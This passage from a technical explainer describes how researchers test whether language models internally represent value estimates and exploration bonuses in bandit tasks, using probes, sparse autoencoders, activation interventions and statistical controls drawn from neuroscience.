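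Even after the group rebuilt the model so that it couldn't detect the order of the rounds, its probabilities changed when they replaced an arm's rewards with other numbers that had the same average. These models' probabilities are therefore not exactly a function of Q and N, and the average reward might only roughly match a quantity inside a transformer that plays bandits well.

### Cached computations in mazes

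In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the inside of a three-layer transformer trained in the style of DPT. The model read a record of earlier exploration in a small grid or branching maze and had to choose the best move from a given location. It could often find its way to the reward after seeing it only once or twice.

The group trained linear probes to predict the value of the current location. The probes worked well in the grids, but they worked even better when the group defined value by straight-line distance to the goal, which suggests the model was tracking geometry. In the mazes, the probes worked only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the model through the maze.

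In the mazes, the model seems instead to have computed part of the answer in advance, by marking the tokens for moves along the path from the entrance to the reward as it processed the record. When it had to choose a move, it could look up the tokens for its current location and get the right move from them. Fang and Rajan tested this by limiting which tokens the final position could attend to in the last layer. The model's output didn't change when that position could attend only to tokens involving the current location, as long as those tokens were on the path.

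Unlike in a bandit problem, the reward in these tasks is in one fixed place, so the model doesn't need to average noisy rewards, and it doesn't choose what to explore. Still, a transformer playing a bandit could also store partial results at earlier tokens. For example, the token for the latest blue reward could hold a running average for blue, which the final position would need to look up only if it was relevant to the choice.

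### Language models trained to imitate UCB

*When Greedy Wins* further trained two ordinary language models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, on bandit problems. The models read a summarised history and reason in writing before choosing an arm. One version of the training used 32,000 examples in which the text calculates the UCB sum for every arm. Another gave the model a reward of 1 whenever its choice matched UCB's, and did not prescribe how it should reason.

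The models trained with these rewards didn't settle on the UCB formula. After training on normally distributed rewards, the 7B model's written reasoning used the following sum 98% of the time:

Q + C√(ln(N + 1) / N)

The model's formula has ln(N + 1) where the teacher's has ln t, so an arm's bonus doesn't grow while the model isn't choosing that arm. In the five-button example, with the teacher's value of C = 0.5, purple scores highest under the teacher's formula, barely ahead of yellow. Under the model's formula, the highest score goes to blue, the greedy choice.

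The change helps explain why the model earned slightly more than its teacher on average but more often stopped choosing the best arm. The trained model never chose the best arm after round 50 in 7.8% of 300-round games, compared with 3.1% for UCB and none for the model before training. Each agent played 64 games, so the difference between the trained model and UCB is five games versus two, which is weak evidence on its own.

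Training on worked examples kept the model closer to UCB, but its calculation errors jumped at round 51, just past the 50-round games it was trained on. A model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 also made systematic errors when rewards were negative.

Like other models that reason in writing, these models write out the exploration bonus, so these results don't show whether they would compute one if they had to answer immediately.

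### Exploring without a bonus

Several other rules can make a model explore, or appear to, although none of them requires it to store a bonus:

- **Posterior sampling.** The model needs a probability distribution for each arm, or only each arm's probability of being best. If every mean reward from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the distribution for blue is centred on 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and purple's is centred on 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A random draw for purple beats one for blue about 21% of the time. The pull counts affect these probabilities, so a model that uses this rule should contain some information about uncertainty, but not necessarily as a number that it adds to Q.
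- **Win-stay, lose-shift.** The model repeats its last choice after a reward of 1 and switches after a 0, so it needs only the last line of a raw history. With two arms that pay out with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, it spends about 75% of rounds on the better arm and keeps returning to the other. Unlike UCB, it can make different choices after two histories with the same pulls and wins, if the last rewards differ.
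- **Copying recent choices.** If a researcher supplies a history in which another agent explored, a model that imitates the choices in it will appear to explore too. A model that copied a random line from the five-button history would choose purple 6% of the time without using any of the rewards.
- **Noisy choice.** The model can prefer the arm with the highest value estimate while the program that samples its answer sometimes picks another. Suppose the probability of each button is proportional to exp(Q/0.1). Blue then gets about 50% of choices, green and yellow 18% each, and purple only 3%. The exploration comes from the sampling step, so the activations need not contain anything about uncertainty.

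A value estimate can also include the bonus. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, trained transformers to estimate the total reward from an action and all later rounds, given the history so far. In a bandit, this total can include the benefit of learning about an arm, because a better-informed agent earns more later. If the estimates were perfect, an agent could explore as much as was worthwhile by choosing the arm with the highest estimate. Purple's estimate would then be higher than its average reward suggests, even though the model never calculated a separate bonus for it.

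## How are activations tested for value estimates and bonuses?

Several rules can lead a model to the same choices, so researchers have to examine its activations to find out whether it holds a value estimate or an exploration bonus. They generate histories, choose a token at which to record activations, and calculate the value estimates and bonuses. They then relate the activations at every layer to those quantities and check the result on new histories. Finally, they change the activations to see whether the model's choices change.

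### Generating the histories

The simplest source of histories is the model's own play, but these histories tend to be too alike. The models that Wang and colleagues tested chose the same planet in almost every round, so one arm got nearly all the pulls. Sampling the answers more randomly may not help. The group warns that this mostly changes how the behaviour looks and can produce badly formatted answers instead of real exploration.

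Researchers can also take the choices from an algorithm. *Can LLMs Understand Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks?* (Cohen, Malhotra and Hayes, 2025), a student poster on Llama 3 8B and the five-button problem, used histories from epsilon-greedy and UCB. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) mixed an algorithm's choices with the model's own. In one of its tasks, which had 30 short episodes, the choices were random in the first seven and Llama 3 70B made the rest.

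The algorithm that generates the history affects how value estimates and bonuses vary. UCB pulls the arm with the highest sum of value estimate and bonus, and each pull shrinks that arm's bonus, so after many rounds the sums are close across arms. The bonus is then roughly a constant minus the value estimate, and a neuron that tracked only value would correlate with both. If an agent instead makes 50 random pulls across five arms, each arm gets 10 pulls on average with a standard deviation of only 2.8, so the bonus hardly varies.

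The best histories for this purpose are generated by the researcher without a player. The researcher draws each arm's pull count separately from its chance of a reward, so that value and bonus vary independently. Shuffling the colour names across arms in every history also helps, because if blue were usually the best button, the word "blue" alone would predict a high value. Austin and colleagues also showed that labels affect how much a model explores.

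### Choosing a token

A token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point, so what a researcher can find depends on which token they examine. In a raw history, the activations at the word "blue" in line 30 can contain information about blue from the first 29 lines. The reward at the end of that line is the natural place to look for a TD error, because the model can then compare the outcome with its estimate. Activations at the last token before the choice can reflect the whole history, but they would have to represent the values of all five buttons at once, and in the later layers they may represent only the decision.

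Demircan and colleagues recorded activations at the word "pick", just before the name of the action. In another task, they used the comma before each new word. Recording at the same token prevents differences between words from being mistaken for differences in value. Cohen and colleagues recorded at the token for the selected colour. At that point, the choice is already part of the text, and the activations also contain information about the colour.

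*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines elements such as water and fire to make new ones, and recorded activations for every element the player could choose. A number can take up several tokens, so *LLMs Know More about Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) recorded activations at the last token, the first point at which the model has processed the whole number.

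A bandit prompt can combine some of these advantages if its final question names all five buttons again. Each name then comes after the full history, and the researcher can look for blue's value at "blue" and purple's at "purple".

### Calculating the targets

For each arm, a program calculates Q, N, the bonus and their sum from the same history that the model reads. These are the targets, and the details of their definitions matter. Pan and colleagues used

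U = √(ln T / (n + 1))

where T is the total number of trials and n is how often the player has chosen the element. This is close to a UCB bonus, except that the added 1 gives an untried element a finite value.

Demircan and colleagues took their value estimates from a learning model. In a bandit, where each choice leads only to an immediate reward r, its rule becomes

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The part in brackets is the TD error, and α sets how far one reward moves the estimate. If α is 1/N, the estimate is the ordinary average. With a fixed α of 0.1, which the group used in two of its three tasks, a reward loses 10% of its weight each time the arm is pulled again, so recent rewards count for more. In one task, the group also averaged the TD error over the last four steps because this fitted the model's behaviour and activations well. A target chosen for its fit needs to be tested on data that wasn't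 used to choose it.

An arm's pull count, N, is hard to tell apart from a bonus proportional to 1/√N. If N takes every value from 1 to 20 equally often, its correlation with 1/√N is −0.83, so a neuron that tracked N exactly would account for 69% of the variation in the bonus. Comparing how well the activations predict N, ln N and 1/√N can show which form fits best, but only an intervention can show whether a low count makes the model more or less likely to choose the arm.

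### Identity, rank and difference

The researcher also has to decide which values to look for. In the five-button example, a model that stores values by button would hold 0.60 for blue, 0.50 for green and so on. A model that stores them by rank would hold 0.60 for the best button and 0.50 for the second best. A model could also hold only differences, such as the best button's lead of 0.10. Any of these is enough for a greedy choice, as long as the model also represents which button is best.

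A test for one kind of coding can miss the others. The table shows what a researcher would find by testing for blue's value when the model held something else. It assumes that the five value estimates are independent and have the same normal distribution. R² is the share of the variation in blue's value that a straight-line formula can predict.

| What the model holds | R² for blue's value |
|---|---|
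| Blue's value | 1.00 |
| Blue's value minus the average of the other four | 0.80 |
| The highest of the five values | 0.09 |
| The highest value minus the second highest | 0.00 |

A model could therefore track the best button's lead perfectly without showing any value estimate for blue. Conversely, if a model holds all five values separately, a weighted sum of them predicts the highest value with an R² of 0.45, even though the model does not compute which value is highest. A moderate R² for "the value of the best arm" is therefore weak evidence that the model codes values by rank.

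The directions to test for also depend on the token. At the last token, a model that encodes values by button identity must use a different direction for each button. At the five button names in the final question, it could instead use one shared direction for "the value of the button named here", which would let a researcher fit a single formula to all five positions.

### Single neurons

Suppose hᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron j after history i, and yᵢ is the target, such as blue's value estimate. The most direct test is the correlation between them:

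rⱼ = Σᵢ(hᵢⱼ − h̄ⱼ)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σᵢ(hᵢⱼ − h̄ⱼ)² × Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where h̄ⱼ and ȳ are averages over all histories. The result lies between −1 and 1. Cohen and colleagues looked for associations neuron by neuron in this way, at every layer. In Llama 3 8B, that takes 131,072 comparisons for every target (4,096 neurons × 32 layers), and some of them will look strong by chance.

This test works if a single neuron follows the target closely, but it can fail if the target is spread over many neurons. Suppose each of 400 neurons equals Q plus independent random noise with a standard deviation ten times that of Q. Each neuron's correlation with Q is then 0.10, so it explains 1% of the variance in Q. Averaging all 400 neurons cancels most of the noise, which raises the correlation to 0.89 and the variance explained to 80%.

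### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for the best weighted sum of all the neurons at once. Ridge regression, the usual version for a numerical target, chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ(yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where w·hᵢ is the weighted sum of the neurons and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength.

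The researcher then scores the probe on histories it has not seen:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than the average gets a negative score.

The penalty is necessary because the probe has so many weights. With 4,096 neurons and fewer histories than that, a probe without a penalty can usually fit any list of numbers exactly, even a random one. Having slightly more histories than neurons doesn't solve the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) trained probes without a penalty on 4,500 examples with 4,096 neurons each. If the activations are normally distributed, such a probe's expected squared error on new examples is about eleven times the variation in the target that the activations can't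 predict. If that variation is 5% of the total, the expected R² on new examples is about 0.44 instead of 0.95. The probe can still find a quantity that the model represents almost exactly, but it could easily miss a value estimate that the model represents only roughly.

Researchers choose λ by trying many values on the training data. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000 for transformer activations. *RAPTOR* (2026) chose λ separately for each layer, after rescaling the neurons so that the few that varied most didn't dominate.

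A linear probe misses quantities that the model represents only in a non-linear form. A small neural network is a more flexible probe, but it is also more able to calculate the quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations. The added flexibility may also bring little benefit. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used both kinds of probe to predict the reward a model would earn on a task, and none of its seven neural networks' predictions correlated better with the true values than those from ridge regression, a linear method.

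A probe can also help show whether a quantity is concentrated in a few neurons. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a neural-network probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the neurons with the smallest weights in the probe and checked how well the rest could predict the outcome. If 1% of the neurons are enough, those neurons contain the information, but the other 99% may contain it too.

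### Principal components

Principal component analysis, or PCA, reduces the number of neurons before fitting anything to the target. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. If the columns of U are the first k directions, each activation vector h becomes a list of k numbers:

z = Uᵀ(h − h̄)

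Cohen and colleagues kept five components. They then used logistic regression to classify each prompt as having a greedy or an "anti-greedy" history:

P(greedy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

This classifier has only six numbers to fit, compared with 4,097 if it used every neuron, so it needs far fewer examples.

However, PCA ignores the target when choosing components. In the earlier example, one neuron equals Q + 10m and the other equals 10m, where m is an unrelated feature. The first principal component accounts for 99.8% of the pair's variation, but nearly all of that variation comes from m, and the component predicts only about 0.25% of the variation in Q. The second component accounts for only 0.2% of the pair's variation but contains almost all the information about Q. A researcher who kept only the first component would lose the value estimate, which a linear probe on both neurons would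 recover.

The classifier is trained to tell greedy histories from anti-greedy ones, which differ in many ways, such as how often the same colour appears in a row. It can use any of these differences, so its success doesn't show that the activations contain a value estimate.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that re-describes each activation vector using units called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. In the standard form given by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, the latents a and the reconstructed vector ĥ are

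a = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂a + b₂

where σ is usually ReLU, which keeps the latents from going below 0. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ|aₖ|

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most latents to zero. The researcher then correlates each latent with the target, just as with single neurons. (Pan and colleagues call the latents neurons as well.)

SAEs can help when a quantity is spread over many neurons, because a single latent can respond to a combination of them. They can also reduce the number of comparisons. Demircan and colleagues trained one SAE for each of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, using activations from the tasks they were studying. Only a few dozen latents per layer varied, whereas each layer has 8,192 neurons.

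Like PCA, an SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations without using the target, so it can discard a value estimate that contributes little to the total variation. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary SAEs often find only noisy, very local or token-specific concepts. They may therefore miss a value estimate after a raw history, which depends on fifty lines of text. Correlated features can also cause problems for SAEs with few latents, according to *Feature Hedging* (2025). Value and pull count are correlated in most histories that a player generates. Since latents can't be negative, a signed quantity such as a TD error may need two of them.

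### Checking on new histories

Researchers should score the probe on histories they didn't use to fit it or to choose λ, the layer or the token. They need to split the data by whole histories, because rounds 40 and 41 of one game share almost all their text, and a probe trained on one and tested on the other can succeed by recognising the game. To decode the structure of a network of words, Demircan and colleagues trained a classifier on all their runs but one, tested it on the remaining run, and repeated this for each run. They also assigned the words at random in every run, so the classifier couldn't rely on particular words.

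A stricter test evaluates probes on a different kind of history from the one they were trained on. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on the eighth. For bandits, a researcher could train probes on randomly constructed histories and test them on histories from UCB, where value and bonus are related differently.

It also helps to run the same procedure on data with no real relationship to find. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) did this by randomly reassigning the targets among the activations. If the probe still scores well above zero, the procedure has a mistake. Other explanations for a high score need their own comparisons. For instance, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) compared its probe with predictions based only on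 prompt length.

A positive control tests the method on a case where the quantity is certainly present. The algorithm-guided prompts of Nie and colleagues are a convenient choice because they include every arm's value estimate and bonus. If a method can't find the bonus in activations from these prompts, its failure to find one when the model sees only the raw history is very weak evidence that the bonus isn't represented. A model trained to choose like UCB without writing anything first would be a closer match to the raw-history case, but *When Greedy Wins* trained its models to write out their reasoning before choosing.

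### Reading a profile across layers

Plotting the held-out R² for every layer shows where a quantity is available. The plot starts with the embedding, the vector for each token before the first layer. At the last token, the embedding is the same for every history that ends with the same word, so a probe can't use it to predict anything about the history. At a button's name, the embedding contains only the colour, so if a probe works there, colour must be correlated with the quantity.

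In other tasks, decoding accuracy changes across layers in different ways. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, R² for estimates of a random process's hidden state rose in the early to middle layers and then stayed high. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), R² for numerical scores in the prompt kept rising into the late layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning* found that the last number in a sequence gradually became harder to decode.

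A rise between layers 10 and 15 means the quantity has become easier to read at that token. The model may have calculated it in those layers, or calculated it earlier at another token and copied it. A fall can mean that later layers have overwritten the quantity or changed its form. If one quantity peaks before another, that doesn't show that the model uses the first and ignores the second, because information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it.

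High probe scores in the last layers need particular caution. The model ends by calculating a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and each logit is a weighted sum of the neurons at the last token. *OLIVIA* (2026) points out that this gives one linear score per action. If a model usually picks the best button, blue's logit will tend to be higher when blue's value is higher, and a probe can detect this. The probe may then have found the model's preference for blue, even if the model has no separate value estimate.

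### Changing the activations

To test whether the model uses a quantity, researchers alter some activations and measure the effect on the output, for example on the blue button's logit minus the average logit of the other buttons. There are four main ways to do this.

Ablation sets a neuron or latent to zero. If the model relied on that neuron or latent, ablating it should change the model's choices in the direction the theory predicts. A general drop in performance is weaker evidence, because removing almost any important part of a model can damage it. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the neurons they had identified with four other sets of equal size, including random neurons and those most useful to a probe for the next token. They still caution that their neurons might overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. With an SAE, replacing the activations with an imperfect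 reconstruction can itself change the output. Demircan and colleagues addressed this by also ablating the latent with the lowest correlation in the same layer.

Researchers can clamp a latent, which fixes it at a chosen value whatever the input, or scale it, which multiplies its normal value by a constant. With either method, they can try several strengths and see whether the model's choice changes gradually, as it should if the latent represents a quantity.

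Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, two histories might differ only in that blue wins 12 of its 20 pulls in the first and 6 of 20 in the second, so its value estimate is 0.60 in the first and 0.30 in the second. The researcher runs the model on the first history but replaces the activations at one layer and token with those from the second. If the model becomes less likely to choose blue, the activations at that layer and token contain information about blue's wins that the model uses. Patching doesn't require a probe, so it can reveal an encoding that the researcher hadn't thought of. But this test doesn't distinguish the value estimate from the total number of wins, because both differ between the two histories.

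Steering adds a vector to the activations. To raise a linear probe's prediction by Δ, the researcher can add

Δ × w / ‖w‖²

Another option is to subtract the average activation in one group of prompts from the average in another, as Cohen and colleagues did with greedy and anti-greedy histories.

The two vectors can point in different directions. In the pair of neurons Q + 10m and 10m, the probe's weights are 1 and −1, so steering with them would raise the first neuron and lower the second, whereas a real increase in Q changes only the first. Steering with the difference between averages would also change only the first neuron, provided that m has the same average in both groups.

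A probe can predict well and still be useless for steering. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes trained without a penalty on large weights had almost no effect when used for steering, while ridge probes, which have that penalty, mostly worked. In one of its two settings, the unpenalized probe also predicted new data better. If steering fails, the model may not use the quantity, or the researcher may have used the wrong vector.

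### A complete test with five buttons

The following test brings these steps together for an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers immediately, without written reasoning.

1. **Build 6,000 raw histories of 50 presses each.** Give every button one press, then pick at random from all the possible ways to divide the other 45. Each button's pull count then has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 7.7, well above the 2.8 from random play. Draw each button's chance of a reward separately, between 0.1 and 0.9, and generate its rewards. Shuffle the order of the presses and assign the colours at random.
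2. **Write the prompts.** Explain the game, give the history, and ask which button to press next, naming all five in random order. End with the start of an answer, such as "I press the button", so that the next token is a colour.
3. **Record the activations.** Save the residual stream at the five names in the question and at the last token, for the embedding and all 32 layers. At two bytes per number, this takes up about 10 GB. Save the logits of the five colours too.
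4. **Calculate the targets.** For each button, these are Q, N, the bonus √(2 ln 50 / N), the sum of Q and the bonus, and Q minus the average of the other four. For each history, add the highest Q and its lead over the second highest. Include total wins and the button's last reward as rival explanations.
5. **Fit the probes.** Use 4,000 histories to fit ridge regressions, 1,000 to choose λ and the layer, and 1,000 for the final scores. At the names, fit one probe for all five buttons. At the last token, fit a separate probe for each colour.
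6. **Run the controls.** Repeat the fitting with shuffled targets, and again with prompts that print every button's value estimate and bonus. Then find pairs of buttons in the test histories with equal value estimates but different pull counts, like green and yellow in the example. The bonus probe should give the higher prediction to the less-pressed button clearly more than half the time.
7. **Intervene on value.** In the training histories, subtract the average activation at the names of buttons with a Q near 0.30 from the average for those near 0.60. In the test histories, subtract this difference at the name of a button with a Q near 0.60. If the model uses the value estimate, that button's logit should fall relative to the others.
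8. **Intervene on the bonus.** Do the same with buttons pressed 3 times and 20 times, subtracting the difference at the name of a button pressed 3 times. If the model has an exploration bonus, this should make the button less likely. If the model prefers familiar buttons, it should make the button more likely.
9. **Compare with other vectors.** Repeat both interventions with 100 random vectors of the same length. Repeat them at the last token too, with vectors calculated separately for each colour, since the model may already have copied the information there by the chosen layer.

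## When does a correlation mislead?

A neuron can correlate with an arm's value estimate or exploration bonus even in a model that computes neither. The neuron may track something else that rises and falls with the estimate or bonus, or the match may be a coincidence found by checking thousands of neurons. Probes can succeed for similar reasons. Many of the remedies come from neuroscience, where researchers have long disputed whether neurons in the brain represent the values of actions.

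### Value, bonus and pull count

In the five-button example, the correlation between the value estimates and the bonuses is −0.90. A neuron that tracked only Q would predict 81% of the variation in the bonus, so a researcher looking for a bonus would seem to find one. Most histories from actual play have this problem, and it would arise even if all five buttons were equally good. A player who follows the rewards tends to drop a button after bad luck, which leaves it with both a low average and a low pull count.

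If the researcher assigns the pulls at random instead, Q and the bonus no longer correlate, but they are still not independent, because Q varies more after fewer pulls. For a button that pays out half the time, the standard deviation of Q is 0.29 after 3 pulls but 0.11 after 20. A neuron that responded to unusually high or low values of Q would therefore still correlate with the bonus. Comparing buttons with exactly the same Q, like green and yellow, avoids this.

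The researcher can separate the bonus from a button's pull count, N, by varying the total number of pulls, t, while keeping N fixed. For a button with 5 pulls, the bonus is 1.09 when t is 20 and 1.32 when t is 80, but the activation of a neuron that only tracks N would be the same in both cases.

But a neuron that tracked prompt length would also change in the same direction as the bonus. A stricter check is to square t and double N, which leaves the bonus unchanged because squaring t doubles ln t. For example, a button pressed 4 times out of 10 has the same bonus, 1.07, as one pressed 8 times out of 100, although both the count and the prompt length differ. A neuron that tracks the UCB bonus should have the same activation in both cases. A neuron that fails this check could still encode a simpler bonus, such as √(1/N), which ignores t.

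### The best of 131,072 neurons

Of the 131,072 correlations per target in Llama 3 8B, about 6,550 would pass the usual 5% significance level by chance. With 200 independent prompts, neurons that are independent of each other, and a target unrelated to the activations, the largest positive correlation would be about 0.31 on average. A reader who saw only that neuron's scatter plot might well conclude that the neuron represents the target.

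Real neurons aren't independent, because much of the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next. But even if all 32 layers were exact copies, leaving only 4,096 different neurons, the expected maximum correlation would still be about 0.25. Adding prompts lowers the maximum much more than this overlap does. With 2,000 prompts, the expected maximum over all 131,072 neurons falls to about 0.10.

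The simplest remedy is to test the chosen neuron on new histories. If it reached 0.31 by chance, its expected correlation there is zero. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, calls using the same data for selection and testing "double dipping" and warns that it distorts results.

A permutation test can use all the data at once. The researcher shuffles the targets across prompts, recalculates every correlation and records the largest absolute value. After 1,000 shuffles, the threshold for the real data is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Each shuffle leaves the activations unchanged, so the threshold accounts for how similar the neurons are to each other.

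The shuffled runs have to repeat every choice the researcher made. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared a probe's accuracy at each layer with 200 shuffled runs. From layer 16 onwards, the real accuracy was higher than in all 200, giving p = 1/201, or about 0.005, at each layer. The result is credible because so many layers passed. A single layer out of 32 reaching p = 0.05 would have meant little, since at least one would do so by chance 81% of the time if the layers were independent.

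### Slow drift

Shuffling fails when successive measurements resemble each other. This is the main issue in the dispute about value neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards. Several studies had reported that between 10% and 40% of striatal neurons represent the value of an action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that the standard tests can produce such percentages from neurons that represent no values.

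In one simulation, a player learned to choose between two actions over four blocks of trials, with reward probabilities changing between blocks. Some simulated neurons had firing rates that tracked the value of one action, while others had rates that drifted at random, independently of the task. The standard test regresses a neuron's activity on the estimated values of both actions and classifies it as a value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients is significant. The test classified 42% of the neurons that tracked value as value neurons, but it also classified 42% of the drifting neurons that way, when about 10% would be expected by chance.

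The test is valid only if the trials are independent. But value estimates change slowly as the player learns, and so do the drifting neurons. Two slow curves often rise or fall together for long stretches, and the test counts every trial in such a stretch as separate evidence of a relationship. Longer sessions don't solve this problem, and they make it worse for randomly drifting neurons, because a correlation of the same size becomes more statistically significant as the number of trials grows.

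Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found the same problem in real recordings. When they paired neurons from a monkey's motor cortex with unrelated value estimates from their simulation, 36% were wrongly identified as value neurons, as were 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) reports that 70.5% of about 40,000 neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin during the recording. After a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests, 34.7% were still significant, as were 41.5% in a test that shuffled the prices.

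As a remedy, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed session permutation, which tests whether a neuron's activity correlates more strongly with the values in its own session than with those in other sessions. If the neuron's activity only drifts, the correlation should be no stronger for its own session. The table shows the share of neurons that each test classified as value neurons. The rat recordings came from an earlier study of reward learning, and the researchers applied a stricter threshold of 1% to them.

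| Neurons | Standard test | Session permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated value neurons | 42% | 29% |
| Simulated drifting neurons | 42% | about 10% |
| Recordings from rats' basal ganglia | 32% | 3.6% |

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalyzing their own recordings from rats that chose between two arms of a maze. They simulated neurons with realistic drift but no value signals, and confirmed that session permutation and three similar tests classified only about 5% of them as value neurons, as expected by chance. In the real recordings, the other three tests classified significantly more than 5% as value neurons in every area examined except one part of the striatum. Session permutation classified fewer, but the share was still above chance in several areas, including the striatum.

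They also argued that session permutation can be too strict. All their sessions had similar blocks, so the values in one session often resembled those in another, and a real value neuron could correlate with both. The two groups analysed different recordings, so their results don't contradict each other. The reply makes a good case that value signals exist in the brain, but it confirms that the standard test overcounts them.

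A language model's activations can change slowly over a text. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), activations at different positions are more correlated in deeper layers, because those layers represent features that persist over longer stretches of text. If a researcher records every round of a single 100-round bandit history, the pull counts can only rise, and the value estimates also change slowly, since one reward can move an arm's average by at most 0.05 after 20 pulls.

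Suppose that a neuron and a value estimate are unrelated, but that each correlates with itself at 0.9 from one round to the next, 0.81 over two rounds, and so on. The 100 rounds then contain about as much information as 10 or 11 independent prompts, and a standard test at the 5% level would report a relationship about half the time. Since the drift is slower in deeper layers, false positives could become more common there, and a plot across layers might look as if the model were building up its value estimates.

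Recording each history only once avoids the problem, provided that the histories are independent. To follow a quantity from round to round, a researcher can adapt session permutation by pairing the activations from one history with the values from another of the same length. The other history can also be generated from the same rules, which The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* calls a "pseudosession". The objection from Shin and colleagues applies here too, so the best arm and the order of events should differ between histories.

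These tests are harder to use when the model plays its own games. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, explain that simple randomisation isn't possible if what a subject sees depends on its earlier choices. They instead redraw some of the random events in an experiment while holding others fixed, such as all the choices and rewards. This doesn't help with value estimates, because the choices and rewards completely determine Q. It is easier to use histories written by the researcher.

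### Values and preferences

The second problem that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein described doesn't depend on drift. A player can learn to prefer the better of two actions without estimating the value of either. Their example stores a single number W and chooses action 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−W))

W changes after each choice, making the player more likely to repeat that choice if it was rewarded and less likely if it wasn't. The researchers simulated neurons that tracked only P, and the standard test classified 38% of them as value neurons. Adding the player's choice to the regression reduced this only to 36%.

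The preference P tends to rise with the first action's value and fall with the second's, so neurons that track P correlate weakly with both values. Because these neurons are noisy, often only one of the two correlations is significant, and the test then misclassifies the neuron as tracking a single value.

The remedy is to test each neuron against the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities, which are uncorrelated if the probabilities have equal variance. A neuron that tracks one action's value should correlate with both, while a preference neuron should correlate only with the difference. In simulations that also removed the drift problem, this test found 32% of the value neurons and misclassified 5% of the preference neurons.

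A researcher can run a similar test with five buttons by raising every button's share of wins by the same amount. Blue's value estimate rises, but its lead over the others stays the same. If the activation of a supposed value neuron for blue doesn't change, the neuron tracks a comparison between buttons. If the activation rises, the neuron could track either blue's value or the overall reward rate, so the researcher still needs to change blue's wins alone and then the other buttons' wins alone.

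Single neurons may not fit either description. Shin and colleagues found that many value neurons in their recordings also responded to the sum or difference of the two values, which suggests that brain areas mix these signals. A language model could mix them too.

### Probes that learn the task

A flexible probe may calculate a quantity itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech. For comparison, they also gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

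A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on parts of speech was almost the same as the linear probe's, but it is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorised most of the task. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

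In a bandit problem, a researcher could assign a random value to each combination of wins and pulls and use it in every history. For example, every arm with 3 wins in 6 pulls might get 0.71, and every arm with 4 wins in 6 pulls might get 0.12. If a probe predicts these values as well as it predicts the real averages, it has probably memorised the combinations. Shuffling the targets across histories instead leaves no consistent rule to learn, so it tests only for overfitting and leaks between the training and test data.

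Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the original control task is too easy, because a lookup table with no learned weights can solve it for every word in the training data. Control tasks are more useful for comparing probes than for deciding whether a single score is high enough.

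### Answers in the text

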